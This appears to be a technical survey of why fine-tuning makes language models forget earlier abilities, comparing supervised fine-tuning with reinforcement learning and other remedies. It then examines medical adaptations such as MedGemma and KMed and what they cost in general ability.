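Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed that KL(base‖new), measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The SFT models for mathematics and chemistry were trained on answers from stronger models. The RL models were rewarded only for success, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. The study then measured forgetting on six general benchmarks.

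The balance between learning and forgetting depends on training settings, so researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best combinations of new-task and general scores. As new-task scores rose, general scores barely changed with reinforcement learning (RL) but fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most sharply in mathematics. SFT on chemistry produced this trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger models didn't avoid it.

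The researchers needed far more training runs to look for the cause than were practical with language models, so they used a small image network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "4" was correct for a picture of an 8. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. SFT imposed an arbitrary choice among the correct answers, such as 0 for every even digit, while RL rewarded all of them equally.

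Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed the same curve for every method when plotted against KL(base‖new). The fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues also drew SFT labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the base network's own. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another run, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These are the best tests of the account because they change the distance from the base network while keeping the algorithm the same, but both used the image network.

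Other measures predicted forgetting less well in that network. R² was 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in the weights and about 0.5 for changes in internal activations. It was 0.93 for KL(new‖base), so the direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered there.

The accompanying theorem is specifically about KL(new‖base). In an idealised form, RL repeats two steps: it samples answers and keeps the correct ones, then moves the model towards them. Removing the wrong answers from a distribution and rescaling the rest gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(new‖base). For example, if three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first is wrong, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Under certain conditions, repeating the two steps leads to the correct solution closest to the base model, among those the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet one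 of those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of a real training run. It also doesn't explain why a shift on the new task should damage performance on old ones, and Shenfeld and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no mechanism for this.

### Learning from the model's own answers

RL trains on the model's own answers and can make wrong answers less likely, whereas SFT trains on outside answers and does not make wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld's group tested which of these differences reduces forgetting by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as it learned, caused about as little forgetting as full RL. Training on outside answers, with wrong ones to avoid as well as right ones to imitate, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore seems to come from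 training on answers sampled from the model's current version, which is called on-policy training.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with different tasks and models. They trained four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on following instructions (IFEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average loss in score on the tasks a model had not been trained on, competition mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, they trained the models to imitate correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For RL, they used GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, and REINFORCE, a simpler, older method. The table gives results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

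| Target task | Method | Llama 8B: gain | Llama 8B: loss elsewhere | Qwen 7B: gain | Qwen 7B: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| | REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
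| | REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with GRPO forgot far less than those trained with SFT in every case, though SFT produced larger gains on IFEval. In these experiments, GRPO included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could have explained the reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues got similar results without the penalty, except with Llama models trained on IFEval.

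Some of the SFT losses probably come from a change in the form of the model's answers rather than from lost knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, the Llama 8B model's win rate fell from 41.6% to exactly zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL. Even a chat model that had lost some knowledge would still win some comparisons.

A further experiment conflicts with the simplest version of this account. Chen's group used SFT to train each model on correct answers it had produced before training. By the theorem's logic, these data should be nearly ideal, since they come from the base model's own distribution with the errors removed. Yet the models forgot severely. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points elsewhere, more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating the larger model. The researchers kept at most five answers per question and trained on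 them twice, so the model may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them.

Generating new answers at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. SFT then roughly matched or exceeded the target accuracy achieved by imitating the larger model, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

RL preserves old abilities, which may seem odd because it tends to concentrate probability on a few good answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relates SFT and RL to opposite directions of KL divergence between the model and a target distribution. SFT averages over answers from the target, so it penalises the model for missing any of them, while RL averages over the model's own answers, so it penalises the model for producing answers the target lacks. Described this way, SFT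 seems like it should preserve more.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when this intuition fails. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. A model with only one curve has to stretch or move it to reach the new task. In that case, RL's direction of KL lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old curve, slightly more than the 0.64 lost with SFT's direction. A model with two curves can move one and leave the other alone. SFT's direction then lost 0.12 of the overlap, while RL's left the old curve largely intact. When they placed the new task further away, RL's direction caused forgetting too. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so it is presumably more like the model with two curves, but the simulation can't establish that.

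### Where distance is a poor guide

Chen's group also measured the divergence KL(base‖new) for their two smaller models, using 100 examples per task. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task. But in four of the six comparisons between ordinary and self-taught SFT, the version with the smaller divergence forgot more.

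Pooling different tasks probably weakens the correlation. After GRPO on Countdown, the small Qwen model had a KL divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. After self-taught SFT on MMLU, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points. KL may help rank methods on one task, but there is no particular value above which a model forgets too much.

In *GFT* (2026), SFT gave a small mathematics model the largest divergence from the base model and the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the base model and kept most of its earlier ability. By contrast, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more prior ability after RL than after SFT, even though RL produced a larger KL divergence from the base model.

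To look for an explanation, they identified the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that the model used to answer chemistry questions. Of the heads the base model used, 68% remained in use after RL and 52% after SFT. The study is a weak test of Shenfeld's proposal because they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and started RL from the SFT model, which gave the two methods different starting points. The heads they traced also served the new task, and preserving them doesn't necessarily preserve anything else.

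Huan and colleagues measured how much mathematics training had changed their models, both in their outputs and internally. The RL model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the SFT model trained without thinking text. They also checked where the base model would have ranked each token the trained models wrote among the possible next tokens. The average rank differed by 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for that SFT model.

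In one example, the models were asked for a resignation email. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's response had shifted in rank, including the angle brackets the request had asked for. The "think" SFT model's response had 158 shifted tokens, many of them deliberation words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The counts exaggerate the difference because a longer response has more tokens that can shift, but the words are consistent with the earlier finding that SFT had taught the model to deliberate when it didn't need to.

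For the internal measurement, Huan's group compared the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text, with those of the base model. They reduced the states to two coordinates and measured how far the average position had moved.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, "think" | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
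| SFT, "no-think" | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 |

The RL model moved least in every group, as the account predicts. But on the non-reasoning tasks, the "think" SFT model moved almost as little, even though its scores there fell sharply while the RL model's rose. Alibaba's finished model moved furthest, and it follows instructions far better than the base model. Internal movement is therefore not a measure of damage, because broad, careful training also moves a model a long way while making it more useful.

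### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of what a model loses, as well as how far training moves it. They divide each response into selecting a strategy for the problem and carrying it out. Training changes how likely the model is to select each strategy on the training problems, and this change spreads to other problems according to how similarly the model represents them.

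After RL, the strategies that survive on another problem are those with the most support from the training problems. To find them, the theory goes through the training problems on which a strategy is valid and adds up their similarity to the other problem. Let S be the strategies with the highest total, M the strategies that solve the other problem, and π₀ the base model's probabilities on it. The chance that the RL model selects a strategy that works is

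π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

In the example with three strategies, S contains B and C. If another task can be solved with A or B, the base model chooses a suitable strategy 80% of the time. After RL, the model does so 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, of the time. If only A works, the model's chance of choosing it after RL is zero.

SFT keeps only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations, even if others would have solved the same training problems. When the teacher always uses C, S contains only C, and the model has no chance of using A or B. SFT therefore usually discards more strategies than RL, but it can do better than RL on the other task if the teacher's strategy happens to suit it. The theory may also explain why solutions from a Qwen teacher did broader damage to a Gemma model than to a Qwen one. A teacher from the same family is more likely to demonstrate strategies the student already favours.

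The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has a fixed library of strategies that training can't add to. The features it uses to recognise problems are also fixed, and different training problems share none of them (though the proof extends to a somewhat weaker condition). Training runs until the model stops changing. RL also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is never zero but small enough to have almost no effect.

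That penalty matters more than its size suggests, because without it the model in this theory ends up using only the valid strategy that was most likely at the start. The example would then end at 0, 1, 0, with a KL(new‖base) of 1.20, which is still closer to the base model than SFT but no longer the closest solution. Shenfeld's theorem idealises RL differently, so in it RL reaches the closest solution without a penalty, but real runs stop well before either limit.

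Cheng's group compared 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics RL, using another language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.38 to 0.78. On one programming question, the base model used binary search in eight responses, nested loops in six and a sorted list of positions in two. After RL, all 16 responses used binary search. In 12.7% of cases, the RL model used strategies that were absent from the base model's 16 responses. The model could still be drawing on a fixed library of strategies, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one.

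The theory assumes that the model's internal features never change, so it doesn't cover damage to those features or to knowledge. It also doesn't cover correct answers in a form that the marking program can't read. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that a change in strategy may be only the early phase of forgetting. In the experiment, small models were trained on an artificial language, then fine-tuned on text generated without some of its grammatical rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own text, but they could still interpret text that used those rules until they had been fine-tuned for much longer.

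### Lower learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, so lowering it is the simplest way to keep a model close to where it started. The two most relevant experiments gave conflicting results about the drawbacks of doing this. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate for self-taught SFT to a tenth, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same gain on the target task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

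Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found much better trade-offs between task gains and general ability by varying the learning rate together with the batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data, which partly makes up for each update being smaller. On a tool-use task, one such setting gained 1.03 points less but kept 9.27 points more general ability. The test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one question.

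They also revisited the worst case of SFT forgetting in Chen's experiments, Llama 8B trained on MMLU. With a different training setting, SFT matched GRPO's MMLU score with essentially no loss elsewhere. Most of the original 38.5-point loss therefore came from the training settings rather than SFT itself.

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary SFT and with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that, like SFT, learns from written examples. In SDFT, one copy of the model writes answers without seeing the example answer, and another copy that does see it acts as teacher and corrects them. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of gain on the target task and change in general ability.

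| Target task | Method | Gain (points) | General loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was about as good as SDFT, the on-policy method. Choosing the settings by chemistry score alone would have raised SFT's score by another 2.2 points but lowered its general ability by 7.1. SDFT kept a clear advantage on bar-exam questions, where it gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3 when the loss of general ability had to stay within 3 points. On-policy training is therefore not always necessary, but on some tasks SFT with a lower learning rate doesn't match it.

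These results are evidence against the idea that SFT causes forgetting because its answers come from outside the model. They are still consistent with a link between distance and forgetting, since smaller updates may succeed by keeping the outputs close to the base model's. They challenge *RL's Razor* less than *Retaining by Doing*, because *RL's Razor* had already compared the best results from a range of learning rates.

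Most of the decline in general ability occurred on tests that require a written response, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Joshi's group looked for a way to detect harmful runs without general tests, but neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss distinguished them. Three general tests, of knowledge, mathematics and refusals, were enough to select the same settings as the full set of nine categories.

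### Replaying old data

Replay mixes earlier or more general material into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses its effect in a mathematical model with one old and one new behaviour. With only new data, the best solution for supervised fine-tuning gives the old behaviour a weight of zero, even if the model could represent both perfectly. If a fraction λ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best solution gives it a weight of λ.

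In this model, the new task loses whatever share the old one regains. In a language model, the new task should lose less than that, because the prompt usually shows which behaviour is needed, so the two tasks don't have to compete. The loss of training time is more certain, because with a fixed number of examples, a 20% replay share leaves a fifth fewer for the target domain.

Replay can help in RL too, because the model forgets some of what it learns during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the problems a model learns from keep changing during RL, even if the problem set is fixed. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, so the effective training data shift as the model improves.

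To isolate the effect of training order, researchers saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the base models. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and field. On coding problems, a Llama model's final success rate on each problem was an average of 12.4 points below its earlier best after training in the original order, compared with 4.3 points after shuffled training.

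Replaying earlier successes alongside the ordered answers reduced this gap in every case, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. Final single-attempt accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.6 points. Shen and colleagues report that replay during RL itself reduced forgetting, with comparable or higher final accuracy. These experiments replayed answers from the target domain, so they show how to keep what RL has taught the model. They don't measure the drawbacks of using general data to protect abilities in other fields.

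### Low-rank adapters and weight averaging

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 correction to it has 131,072 adjustable numbers, or 0.8% as many, which limits the kinds of change training can make.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, reports that in experiments on code and mathematics, LoRA preserved more of the base model's general ability than full fine-tuning but, at the usual low ranks, learned substantially less of the target domain. Lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning also preserves more general ability at the expense of some learning, and it remains unclear whether LoRA offers a better trade-off. Joshi and colleagues say their comparison should be extended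 to low-rank training, among other settings.

Weight averaging is done after fine-tuning and requires no further training. The developer takes a weighted average of each old weight and its new value, (1 − α) × old + α × new. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, with none of the target gain, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values in between need testing, because a network's abilities don't change in proportion to its weights. In work on image classifiers, Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging could keep high accuracy on the target data while making the model more reliable on other kinds of images, so the loss of target gain can be small.

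SDFT uses a related idea during training. Its teacher starts as the base model, and after each update the teacher's weights move 1% or 5% of the way towards the student's. The final model is the student, however, so the results don't show what a model would lose from averaging the final weights.

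## Medicine: adapted models compared with their general base models

Hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside company, so many need a model small enough to run on their own computers. To meet this need, developers have trained open general models further on medical material. Most of the first generation were not clearly better at medicine than their base models, which makes any loss of general ability harder to accept. Newer medical models usually beat their base models on exam questions, but the gains don't carry over reliably to other medical work, and the next general model is often better than the adapted one.

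### The first generation of medical models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their general base models. Most of the developers had continued pretraining the base model on biomedical articles. The tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge, and each prompt included three worked examples (the 3-shot setting). The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in 49.8%.

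To compare the models fairly, Jeong's group chose a prompt for each one separately, testing up to 110 combinations of format and examples on practice questions. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. BioMistral-7B was the only adapted model that won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples, and both it and its base model scored fairly low.

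Earlier papers had reported gains because they used looser comparisons. When Jeong's group repeated the test without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under the careful procedure. The medical models won 70.5% when the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any higher score as a win. Part of this rise comes from eliminating ties, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time. Most of the rest probably comes from giving the base model a prompt chosen for the medical model.

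The form of the answer explains many of the losses too. In the main test, the models wrote their answers, and the marking program counted ambiguous ones as wrong. Jeong's group also ran a version in which the models could only choose an option letter. There, the medical models' 3-shot losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while their wins hardly changed, at 11.2%. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at giving a clear answer, without making them much better or worse at medicine.

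A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good. Nine of the 13 question sets were single subjects from MMLU, some with only about 100 questions, so a real difference of several points could go undetected. But such chance errors should hide gains as often as losses, so they can't explain why losses outnumbered wins.

An extended study by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covered ten medical language models and added questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, in the 3-shot setting, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their base models, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on each task to test whether medical pretraining gave a better starting point. It raised accuracy on knowledge questions by an average of 1.6%, but did not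 help with clinical notes.

General models may have had little left to learn from the medical training text. Most of the medical models were trained on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and common pretraining collections already include many of the same papers. Removing medical text from pretraining, which a later section covers, tests its contribution more directly.

### Newer models and exam questions

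Google's MedGemma models show how the training has changed. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the developers added no medical text to the pretraining of Gemma 3, Google's general model, because its original data was already so broad. They trained it to imitate a larger model's answers to about 400,000 medical questions, half of them written by the larger model itself, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

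On MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 64.4%, compared with 50.7% for Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7%, compared with 74.9%, though it also used extra computation when answering. Both versions had practised for this kind of exam by training on other MedQA questions. On MedXpertQA, a harder test that the developers kept out of training, the gain was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter version (from 11.6% to 14.2%) but still substantial for the larger one (from 15.7% to 25.7%).

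*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) repeated the MedQA comparison with compressed copies of the two 4-billion-parameter models. Gemma 3 got 46.4% of the 1,273 questions right and MedGemma got 53.3%, a gain of 6.8 points before rounding. MedGemma alone was right on 231 questions and Gemma 3 alone on 144, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 4 to 10 points. The gain is therefore statistically significant, but half the size of the one Google reported. The compression and the different prompts may explain the difference.

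Buskila also tested retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause forgetting. The passages came from explanations of answers to Indian medical entrance exams. Adding them raised Gemma 3's score by 0.9 points and lowered MedGemma's by 1.9, but neither change was statistically significant. Fine-tuning was clearly the better choice here, but the experiment covers only one small model size and one collection of passages. MedGemma had also trained on questions from the same Indian exams, so the passages may have given it little new information.

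*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. It scores each model by a weighted mean win rate, which summarises how the model compares with the others, so the figures below are not accuracies. The verifiable tests have checkable answers, while other language models grade the open-ended ones.

| Medical model | General base model | Verifiable tests, base → medical | Open-ended tests, base → medical |
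|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 → 0.378 | – |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 → 0.502 | – |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 → 0.552 | – |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 → 0.552 | – |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 → 0.598 | 0.516 → 0.568 |

Warner and his co-authors conclude that medical fine-tuning is quite useful, but two of the gains they report are doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, AntAngelMed and Ling Flash 2.0 score almost the same (0.489 and 0.487). The researchers also warn that Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not. In their tests, reasoning training usually raised medical scores whether or not it involved medicine, so it could explain Baichuan-M2's whole gain. A newer general reasoning model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, narrowly beat Baichuan-M2 on the verifiable tests (0.559 to 0.552) but did worse on the open-ended ones (0.413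 to 0.476).

The Baichuan-M3 comparison avoids this problem because both models reason before they answer. Medical training did not raise scores on the verifiable tests but clearly raised them on the open-ended tests. It may therefore have improved how the model responds to patients and doctors more than it added to the model's knowledge.

Warner's group also had to write a more lenient marking program. In early trials, medical models were among those most likely to choose the right answer but give it in the wrong format.

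### Exams, hospital records and medical terms

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test built from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. It is meant to be closer to hospital work than exam questions, which present a tidy case with a short list of answers. The model reads the patient's diagnoses and history, then chooses the missing medication or the right procedures from eight options, more than one of which may be correct. The answer key is what the hospital did, which may not be the only reasonable choice.

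They ran 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on MR-Bench and on eight existing benchmarks, mostly exam-style. Twelve of the 13 beat their base models on the existing benchmarks, and the exception seems to have had faulty weights. The results on hospital records varied much more, as this selection shows.

| Model | Base model | Existing benchmarks, base → medical (%) | MR-Bench, base → medical (%) |
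|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 → 51.6 | 37.1 → 26.9 |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 → 59.8 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 → 58.4 | 40.4 → 41.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 57.8 | 28.5 → 37.3 |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 57.9 | 28.5 → 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (no medical training) | – | 66.0 | 43.6 |

MedGemma gained 7.6 points on the existing benchmarks and lost 10.2 on hospital records. Most of the loss came from choosing procedures, where its score fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. This could be partly because it failed to list several answers in the required form, given what Warner's group found about medical models and formatting.

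The benefit also depended on how good the base model was. Similar HuatuoGPT-o1 training added 8.8 points to Llama but only 0.6 to Qwen2.5. All nine medical models made from Llama improved on MR-Bench, but only three overtook the untuned Qwen2.5, so for most of them, switching to a better general model would have raised the score more than the medical training did.

Qwen3-8B, which had no extra medical training, had the highest average among the small models on both sets of tests. On MR-Bench it led the best medical model by only 0.3 points, too little to matter with 1,000 cases. On the existing benchmarks it led by 4.7 points, and even a general Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters beat every medical model in the comparison.

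UltraMedical, which gained on both sets of tests, did worse than its base model, a general Llama model, in a study of medical terms. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested both models on terms from patient records. Llama scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1% at picking the right definition from five, with overlapping confidence intervals. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1% at deciding whether a word was specialist jargon in its context, where guessing would score 50%.

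The errors on the second task suggest that medical training changed how readily UltraMedical labels words as jargon more than it reduced the model's knowledge. UltraMedical was wrong and Llama right on 368 questions, and in all but one of these UltraMedical had called an ordinary word jargon, such as "tablet" or "addiction". Llama alone was wrong on 197 questions, and in nearly all of these it had called jargon an ordinary word. UltraMedical's more confident answers were also right less often than their confidence implied.

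To find the cause, Keng and Sun then split each model's output into the contributions of its components. Largely the same components carried the information about jargon in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to some that favoured the answer "jargon". When they kept the network fixed and adjusted only how much each component counted, UltraMedical's score on the second task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while Llama's fell by a point. This resembles the hidden forgetting in earlier experiments, where a model kept its knowledge but applied it badly.

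Keng and Sun caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, because they had only one pair of models and no control over how UltraMedical was trained. They tried to train a controlled version, but the resulting model wasn't reliable enough.

### Exam skill against conversation

Training on one kind of medical task can also reduce performance on another. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, gives several examples. In one, other researchers used RL to train Qwen3-32B on open-ended medical questions, rewarding it according to a checklist of what a good response should contain. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations, rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its accuracy on MedXpertQA, another medical test, fell from 22.4% to 17.6%.

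NAVER's team tried to avoid this when they adapted Gemma 4, Google's newer general model with 31 billion parameters. They trained separate specialists for exam questions, diagnosis and conversation, then trained a single student model on its own answers, using the matching specialist to correct each one. With thinking turned off, the student improved from 23.0 to 41.9 on HealthBench Hard and from 53.9% to 56.3% on MedXpertQA. When the team instead used RL on all the tasks together, the model matched the student's gains in conversation but fell below Gemma 4 on three of four exam-style tests.

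The conversation scores are less reliable than the exam scores. HealthBench uses another language model to judge whether a response meets each item on a doctor's checklist, and longer responses tend to meet more items. NAVER's team report that adjusting for length changes the ranking of the models on HealthBench Hard. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Ren, Fan and colleagues had two judges mark the same responses from a small Qwen model to 500 HealthBench conversations, GPT-4.1 gave a score of 24.7% and GPT-4.1-mini gave 42.0%. That gap is nearly as large as KMed's gain on the harder test, so conversation scores are comparable only when the judge is the same.

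### Newer general models and clinical products

General models improve so quickly that a medical model can fall behind soon after its release. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Google's own tests, in which the updated 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 69.1% on MedQA, up from 64.4%, but Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, scored 76.8%. Gemma 4, with no medical adaptation and its thinking text switched off, scored 53.9% on MedXpertQA, about twice MedGemma 27B's 25.7%. In NAVER's comparison, other developers' medical models scored below Gemma 4 on exam-style tests wherever results were available, with one exception.

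The general models are newer and differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that medical training failed. A fairer test is to adapt the newer model too, and NAVER's results suggest that doing so improves exam scores less. Medical training raised Gemma 3 27B's MedQA score by 12.8 points but Gemma 4's by only 1.3, from 93.1% to 94.4%. With thinking text switched on, medical training changed none of Gemma 4's four exam-style scores by more than 0.3 points. Gemma 4 had little room to improve on MedQA, but it had plenty on MedXpertQA, where its score stayed at 58.6%.

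Doctors also use products that combine a language model with a search of medical sources. In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that frontier general models outperformed two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The comparison is useful for choosing a tool, but it doesn't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, because the products are built around retrieval. They may also differ from a general chatbot in the underlying model, the documents they search, their instructions and the length of their answers. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would need to test the same model with and without medical training in the same retrieval system.

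### The cost outside medicine

Far fewer studies measure what medical training does to other abilities. The best evidence comes from two developers' own reports, which cover four pairs of models. Neither report includes a control model given the same amount of further training on general data.

Google tested MedGemma on three general benchmarks and described the losses as minor.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B |
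|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 43.6 → 39.1 | 67.5 → 60.2 |
| Global MMLU Lite (academic questions in many languages) | 54.5 → 55.5 | 75.1 → 74.5 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 48.8 → 47.3 | – |

The word "minor" describes the last two rows better than the first. On MMLU-Pro, the larger model's error rate rose from 32.5% to 39.8%, so it made over a fifth more mistakes. The test has about 12,000 questions, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

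A difference in testing conditions is harder to rule out. Google's team reused earlier Gemma 3 scores instead of testing the model again, and the same figures appear in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). A change of prompt or scoring program between the two reports could have caused part of the drop.

MMLU-Pro also contains medical questions, which could hide some of the loss in other subjects. Ren, Fan and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter models on the medical questions alone, where MedGemma scored 55.2% and Gemma 3 scored 49.6%. If MedGemma improved on these questions and still lost 4.5 points overall, it must have lost more than 4.5 points on the rest. The two research groups used different test conditions, so this is only an indication.

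NAVER's team trained KMed-31B from Gemma 4 and used the same medical training recipe on Qwen3.8-27B. They tested both models before and after this training and averaged ten runs for each score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 4, thinking off | Qwen3.8, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 97.4 → 98.0 | 97.5 → 98.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 80.3 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 89.7 |
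| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 85.1 → 85.9 | 85.2 → 86.1 |
| τ-bench | using tools in conversation | 70.5 → 69.5 | 71.0 → 71.5 |
| BFCL-v3 | calling software functions | 75.0 → 72.3 | 70.8 → 71.8 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 90.9 → 88.2 | 91.8 → 91.9 |

The Gemma version lost 2.7 points on IFEval and 2.6 on BFCL-v3 but gained on the three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training on mathematics often had a similar effect. The Qwen version lost no points on the six tests. It gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about 17 of 198 questions. Medical training is unlikely to have taught it that much physics and chemistry, so it may have become better at working through hard questions in general.

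The losses may have been so small because NAVER's student model learned from its own answers and was penalised for moving far from a reference model. Both methods tend to reduce forgetting, but the team didn't run the general tests on a version trained without them. They also trained most versions only once, so the losses of two or three points could partly reflect variation between training runs.

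Less careful training on medical text can do far more damage, as Shi and colleagues found when they gave their small chat models written tests. The loss therefore seems to depend more on how developers train the model and how researchers test it than on medicine as a subject.

The evidence is too thin to estimate how much general ability a model typically loses when it is adapted for medicine. Google's and NAVER's benchmarks cover academic questions, mathematics, tool use and checkable instructions. They don't cover ordinary writing, long conversations about other subjects or refusals of harmful requests, although hospital staff would probably use the same model for letters and administration as well as diagnosis.

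## Refusal training and the loss of reasoning ability

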